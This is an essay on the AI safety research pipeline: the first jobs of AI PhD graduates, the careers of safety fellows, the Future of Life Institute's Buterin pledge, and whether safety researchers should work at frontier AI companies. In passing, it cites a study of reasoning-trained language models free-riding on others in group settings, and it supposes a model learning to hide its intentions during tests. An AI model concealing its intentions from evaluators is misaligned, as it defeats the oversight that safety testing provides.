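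AI safety students may react differently, because a more capable AI system gives them something new to study, whereas a mathematician can lose a thesis problem overnight when a system solves it. Etingof and Gerovitch name AI safety as a promising source of jobs for mathematicians. If many discouraged mathematicians followed that advice, safety doctorates would attract more strong applicants, but there would be no more advisors to supervise them.

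AI tools won't necessarily help a doctorate pass the break-even test. In the model, p measures a student's research relative to direct work, so a tool that helps students and company staff equally leaves it unchanged. If companies give their own researchers better models than they sell to universities, p will fall, even if students get more done than before.

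## Where graduates go

About two-thirds of the new AI PhDs who found work in the United States and Canada in 2024 went to companies. The main surveys don't separate AI safety from the rest of AI, so they describe the job market that safety graduates enter but not which jobs those graduates take. Finding that out requires tracking individual graduates, and funders have published little about their fellows' later careers.

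### First jobs of new AI PhDs

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) charts the first jobs of new AI PhDs in its yearly AI Index. The data come from the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association asks university departments about their graduates. The percentages below exclude graduates who did not enter one of the three sectors.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Total | Industry share | Academic share |
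|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 154 | 49% | 47% |
| 2017 | 116 | 60 | 2 | 178 | 65% | 34% |
| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 4 | 249 | 72% | 26% |
| 2021 | 195 | 84 | 2 | 281 | 69% | 30% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77% | 22% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 388 | 72% | 27% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65% | 33% |

Companies hired slightly more new AI PhDs in 2024 than in 2022, but their share of graduates fell by 12 percentage points because the number going into academia rose by 84%. Of the 80 additional graduates, 66 went to academia, 8 to industry and 6 to government. Stanford HAI incorrectly writes in its list of highlights that industry's share stayed flat and that all the growth went to academia.

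The web summary, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), repeats the mistake and gives industry's share in 2024 as 62.75%. Both percentages are correct, but this one uses a larger total, which also counts graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. There were apparently 17 of them, since 288 is 62.75% of 459.

Industry's share of new AI PhDs fell between 2021 and 2024, from 65.4% to 62.75% using the larger total and from 69% to 65% using the smaller one. Comparing the 65.4% that Stanford HAI reported for 2021 in an earlier edition with the 65% for 2024 hides this decline, because the two figures use different totals.

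The peak in 2022 was probably unusual. Many universities froze hiring during the pandemic while technology companies expanded, according to the US National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). Some would-be professors may have gone to companies instead. The National Academies therefore caution against drawing strong conclusions from employment data for 2021 to 2023.

The change looks much smaller compared with earlier years. Industry's share in 2024 was the same as in 2017 and about four points below its 2016–2021 average of 69%. Companies are the main employers of new AI PhDs, as they have been for most of the past decade.

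Some of the change could also come from which departments answered the survey. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives a response rate of 61% for the 2022 survey (182 of 297 departments). In 2024 the rate was 50% (157 of 314). The Computing Research Association warns that comparisons between years can mix real changes with changes in who responded.

Stanford HAI thinks the rise in academic jobs challenges the idea that universities are suffering a brain drain. But the chart covers only new PhD graduates, so it would not show whether universities are also losing the experienced professors who would train future PhD students.

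### How many of the academic jobs lead to supervising students

Stanford HAI does not define "academia" in its notes on the data, so it is unclear whether the 145 academic jobs include postdoctoral researchers (postdocs), who have temporary jobs and usually cannot be a student's main advisor. If the count includes postdocs, the increase may have produced few new advisors.

A US government survey records the postgraduation plans of everyone who earned a doctorate in computer and information science, not only AI specialists, and counts postdocs separately. NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans* gives the 2024 figures, and the National Academies report the 2023 figures.

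| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates who reported their plans | 2,037 | 2,256 |
| Had a definite postdoc | 16.0% | 19.6% |
| Had a definite job | 62.0% | 56.5% |
| Industry, as a share of definite jobs | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| Academia, as a share of definite jobs | 22.3% | 30.3% |
| Tenure-track, as a share of academic jobs | 62.1% | 61.4% |

The government survey also shows the move towards academia. More than 90% of graduates usually answer that survey, so the Taulbee result is less likely to be only an effect of which departments responded. Postdocs cannot explain the whole move either, because the government survey's job figures exclude them.

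Counting postdocs as academic jobs would greatly increase the share of graduates in academia. In 2024, about 386 graduates had academic jobs and 442 had postdocs. Together they made up 48% of everyone with a job or a postdoc, slightly more than the 47% who went to industry. The true academic share would be a little lower because some postdocs work outside universities.

Tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent professorship, are the best guide to how many graduates could soon supervise students. About 237 graduates had one in 2024, up from about 175 the year before. They made up only 10.5% of those who reported their plans, though some postdocs will become professors later.

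Newer figures suggest that competition for these jobs may have increased. In 2025 departments awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates, 16% more than in 2024, according to the Computing Research Association, which follows the same set of departments from year to year. Over the same period, the number of assistant professors in those departments fell by 6.6%. Some assistant professors will have been promoted, so hiring did not necessarily fall by as much. Departments also expected to hire about 11.5% more assistant professors the following year.

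Higher pay draws graduates towards companies. The National Academies report that median salaries for computing researchers in 2023 were $170,000 in industry, $130,000 in government and $110,000 in academia. The academic salary covers nine months. A professor paid at the same rate for all twelve months would make about $147,000, narrowing the gap with industry from $60,000 to $23,000.

Averages like these understate what the most sought-after graduates can earn. At one leading public university, 2022 computer science PhD graduates had an average starting salary of $167,231 and an average signing bonus of $49,914. The National Academies treated salaries of $500,000 or more as rare. But pay for Anthropic's alignment job started at $350,000 in June 2026, so the gap may be far wider for safety researchers sought by frontier AI companies.

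Research cited by the National Academies found that doctoral students who preferred academic careers cared more about autonomy and fundamental research, while those who preferred industry cared more about pay. An AI safety student who wants to set their own research agenda might accept a lower salary at a university. One who wants to test unreleased models might choose a company even if the pay were the same.

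The surveys are least useful for tracking hiring by nonprofits, which employ many safety researchers. Stanford HAI's chart has no category for nonprofits. In the government survey, 3.1% of computer science graduates with definite jobs in 2024 went to nonprofits, or about 40 people nationwide. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR could hire several safety graduates in a year without visibly changing these figures.

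### Following the fellows

Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute chose 51 different doctoral fellows between them, but their lists of fellows include little about later careers. Open Philanthropy describes what its 2020 and 2022 fellows were doing when they won the award. The Future of Life Institute gives a later job for only one of its 15 fellows.

That fellow is Zhijing Jin, now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. In 2022 Jin was a doctoral student at the Max Planck Institute in Germany and ETH Zurich, and held both awards. The institute also lists 11 AI safety papers under the Jinesis AI Lab. One of them found that language models trained to reason can free-ride, letting others contribute to something that benefits the whole group.

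Adam Gleave, another 2022 fellow, runs FAR AI, a nonprofit. Alex Tamkin, a 2020 fellow, probably went to Anthropic. An A. Tamkin co-wrote the company's 2025 report, cited by Stanford HAI, on how university students use its AI model Claude.

| Status in December 2026 | Buterin fellows (15) | Open Philanthropy fellows (41) | All fellows, each counted once (51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
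| Nonprofit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Company | 0 | 1 (probable) | 1 (probable) |
| Government | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed as still studying | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed as having left early | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untraced | 14 | 38 | 48 |

The table can't show which kind of job is most common, because 48 people are untraced. A zero means only that no case has been confirmed. Many of the Buterin fellows are probably still students. Three of the 2022 fellows were about to start their PhDs when they won the award, and five years of funding would last them until 2027. Two others joined the programme in 2025.

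Open Philanthropy's first three classes, 25 people in total, would be a better test because even those who had just started a PhD in 2020 would have finished their fifth year by 2025. Two members of the 2020 class, Ethan Perez and Dan Hendrycks, completed their doctorates and stayed in the field, and MATS cited both as examples of prominent safety researchers. This doesn't show what happened to the other 23.

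Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Gleave both trained at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, so a single research group can prepare people for different kinds of employer. But their careers don't show what a typical alumnus does, because both are well known partly for their success.

Only one of the 51 fellows is confirmed as a professor who can supervise doctoral students, though the true number could be higher. If fellows went straight into tenure-track jobs at the same rate as computer science graduates in 2024, about 10.5% would do so, or five people. If each admitted 1.2 new students a year, together they could admit six a year. That would help a field with so few advisors, but it would take a long time, since the funders began choosing fellows in 2018.

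A fuller search would also need to include people who are harder to find. Universities publish the names and titles of their professors, but companies often don't list their researchers, and someone who leaves a PhD for an unrelated job may delete their academic website. Suppose 20 fellows became professors and 20 became company researchers. A search of public pages that found 19 of the professors but only 10 of the company researchers would make professors seem almost twice as common.

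### Whether the fellowships changed anyone's career

Even a complete list of careers would not show what difference the money made, because the funders chose people who already looked likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy chose fewer than 3% of applicants for its 2020 class, and many of those it chose would probably have had good careers without a fellowship.

Several fellows had entered AI safety before they won the award, so the fellowship can't have brought them into the field, although it may have helped them stay. According to Open Philanthropy, Cynthia Chen and Lauro Langosco had been interns at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Erik Jenner had worked with the center on how systems learn what people want. Gleave was already in the fifth year of a PhD.

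The same caution applies to fellows who later join companies. At least four of the ten 2020 fellows (Tamkin, Perez, Dami Choi and Stanislav Fort) had already spent time at Google. If one of them took a company job after graduating, it would be hard to say whether the fellowship, the earlier experience or the salary had mattered most.

Comparing fellows with the applicants who came closest to winning, as MATS could do, would give better evidence. But Open Philanthropy's programme was so small that the comparison might not settle the question. Suppose 29 of the 41 fellows (71%) worked on safety, compared with 21 of 41 runners-up (51%). Even with a difference this large, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to +40 percentage points, so the data would still be consistent with no effect.

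Counting jobs would miss other effects too. A student who would have worked on safety anyway might have used the fellowship to choose a riskier topic, or to leave an advisor whose grants paid for other research. Researchers could survey fellows about what they would have done without the money, and check the answers against the research plans in their applications.

The funders would also disagree about what counts as success. Open Philanthropy let its fellows decide which research was most valuable. Cody Coleman, a fellow in the 2020 class, worked on making machine learning cheaper. That might help safety researchers with small budgets, but it also makes it easier for everyone to build AI. If Coleman had continued that work at a company, Open Philanthropy could still have considered the fellowship a success. The Future of Life Institute has much firmer views on where its fellows should work.

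### The Buterin pledge

The Future of Life Institute requires Buterin fellows to confirm that they know its view of certain AI companies. Fellows must also agree to give away half their pay if they join one of these companies within two years of completing the fellowship.

The pledge covers companies that are racing to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation of AI. It lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. A fellow who joins such a company, even on its safety team, pledges to donate half of their gross compensation each month, including half of any bonuses or stock options, to a charity that both the fellow and the institute accept.

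Suppose a fellow joins one of these companies for $360,000 a year before tax, which is close to the minimum for Anthropic's alignment job. The fellow would donate $180,000 a year, or $1.8 million over ten years at the same salary.

Because the pledge applies to gross pay, tax could make it much more expensive than it first appears. If the fellow paid 35% tax on the full $30,000, they would have $4,500 a month left after the donation. If they could deduct the whole donation and paid 35% on the rest, they would have $9,750. The amount would depend on the country and its rules on charitable giving.

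The pledge sets a deadline for taking the job but no end date for the donations. A fellow who completed the fellowship on 30 June 2030 would have to donate if they joined OpenAI in May 2032, but not if they joined that August. The most natural reading of "each month" is that donations continue for as long as the job lasts, but someone might argue that they end when the two years are up, about a month after the May start. Fellows may want to ask the institute to settle this in writing before they accept the award.

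The pledge's wording leaves other cases unclear. The two years begin when the fellow completes the fellowship, which may not be the day they finish the PhD. The wording does not cover someone who quits halfway through and goes straight to a company. It also does not cover a listed company that starts to campaign for strong regulation, which would no longer meet the institute's own description but would still be named in the pledge.

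The two-year limit gives fellows a strong reason to wait. Someone who spent 25 months as a postdoc or at a nonprofit could join any company and keep the whole salary. The pledge may delay some moves rather than prevent them. That could still be useful, because a fellow who spends two years elsewhere might decide to stay. But the delay is a serious drawback for anyone who expects AI to change very quickly.

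It is unclear how many people the pledge binds. It applies to anyone who wins an award under the current terms, but the institute does not state which earlier classes agreed to it. The institute lists only two fellows in the class of 2025, and the programme is now paused.

The Future of Life Institute gives two reasons for the condition. It wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest", and it believes that moving from the fellowship to one of these companies does humanity more harm than good.

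A researcher with valuable stock options in an AI company loses money if regulators stop the company from releasing a model, and so may become less willing to conclude that the model is dangerous. Giving away half the options would reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it. Barring fellows from holding any company stock would address it more directly.

The claim that such jobs do net harm is much larger, and the institute doesn't give its reasons alongside the pledge. One possible argument is that safety staff make a company's products more reliable and improve its reputation, which helps it raise money and build more powerful systems sooner. Another is that every researcher who joins a company leaves one fewer person to criticise it from outside. Both are plausible, but neither shows that the harm is greater than the good the researcher does.

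The pledge reduces the financial appeal of these companies without making fellows poor by ordinary standards. In the example, the fellow would keep $180,000 a year before tax, slightly more than the median industry salary for computing researchers in 2023. But the tax on the donated half could leave the fellow with less than someone who earned $180,000 at a nonprofit. A fellow who believes the best safety work happens inside a frontier AI company could still go there, but would need a reason other than pay.

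### Should safety researchers work at frontier AI companies?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit. His appeal is broader than the Buterin pledge, which affects only a few fellows who have not yet joined a company and lets them join if they accept the consequences. Bengio also addresses people who already work at these companies, including some of the most experienced safety researchers.

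The first argument for staying at an AI company is access to unreleased models. If a new model learns to hide its intentions during tests, the company's researchers may be the first able to notice. A university researcher might have to wait until the model is public, and by then it could already have caused harm.

Companies can also apply safety research quickly, as Anthropic did with one fellow's method for responding to jailbreaks. Even when an idea comes from a university, a company needs its own safety researchers to notice it and persuade colleagues to adopt it.

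Finally, a company that loses its safety staff may carry on without them, since it would still have its computers, investors and other researchers. The people who remained might care less about safety, and nobody would argue for delaying a release. On this view, the departures would increase the risk from an already dangerous project.

This last argument is much stronger for a large group than for one person. Suppose a company has 10 safety jobs and 100 qualified applicants who all care about safety. If one applicant turns down an offer, another committed person takes the job, which weakens the case against refusing but also means that a person who accepts adds little. But if 95 refuse, the company can fill at most half the jobs with committed people. Bengio's appeal would have its largest effects, good or bad, only if many people followed it.

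A mass departure could pressure a company in a way that one resignation can't. Executives might slow down to keep staff, or governments might take the departures as a warning. But executives might instead hire less cautious replacements and continue. The more likely outcome depends on how hard the staff are to replace and how much the company needs their approval, and outsiders know little about either.

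The jailbreak defense shows why people can disagree about the same work. It makes dangerous instructions harder to get from a model, which is a clear benefit. It may also make the model safe enough to sell, and so bring in money for training a more powerful one. People who think the company would have released the model anyway will see mostly the benefit, while those who think poor safeguards would have delayed the release will worry more about faster AI development.

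People who leave could strengthen safety research elsewhere. Those with doctorates might become professors and take on students, which would ease the shortage of advisors. Others could join nonprofits or government bodies that test models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. However, all of these have limited openings. Only about 2.4% of American computer science PhDs with definite jobs went into government in 2024, according to NCSES, and many government jobs are closed to foreign graduates.

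Companies' safety teams differ in what they work on and how much influence they have, so a new graduate can judge each company separately. Before accepting an offer, a graduate could ask whether the team has ever delayed or changed a release, whether it can publish results that embarrass the company, and what happened to the last person who objected to a decision. If the team can't give an example of anything it changed, the argument for joining to influence the company from inside is much weaker.
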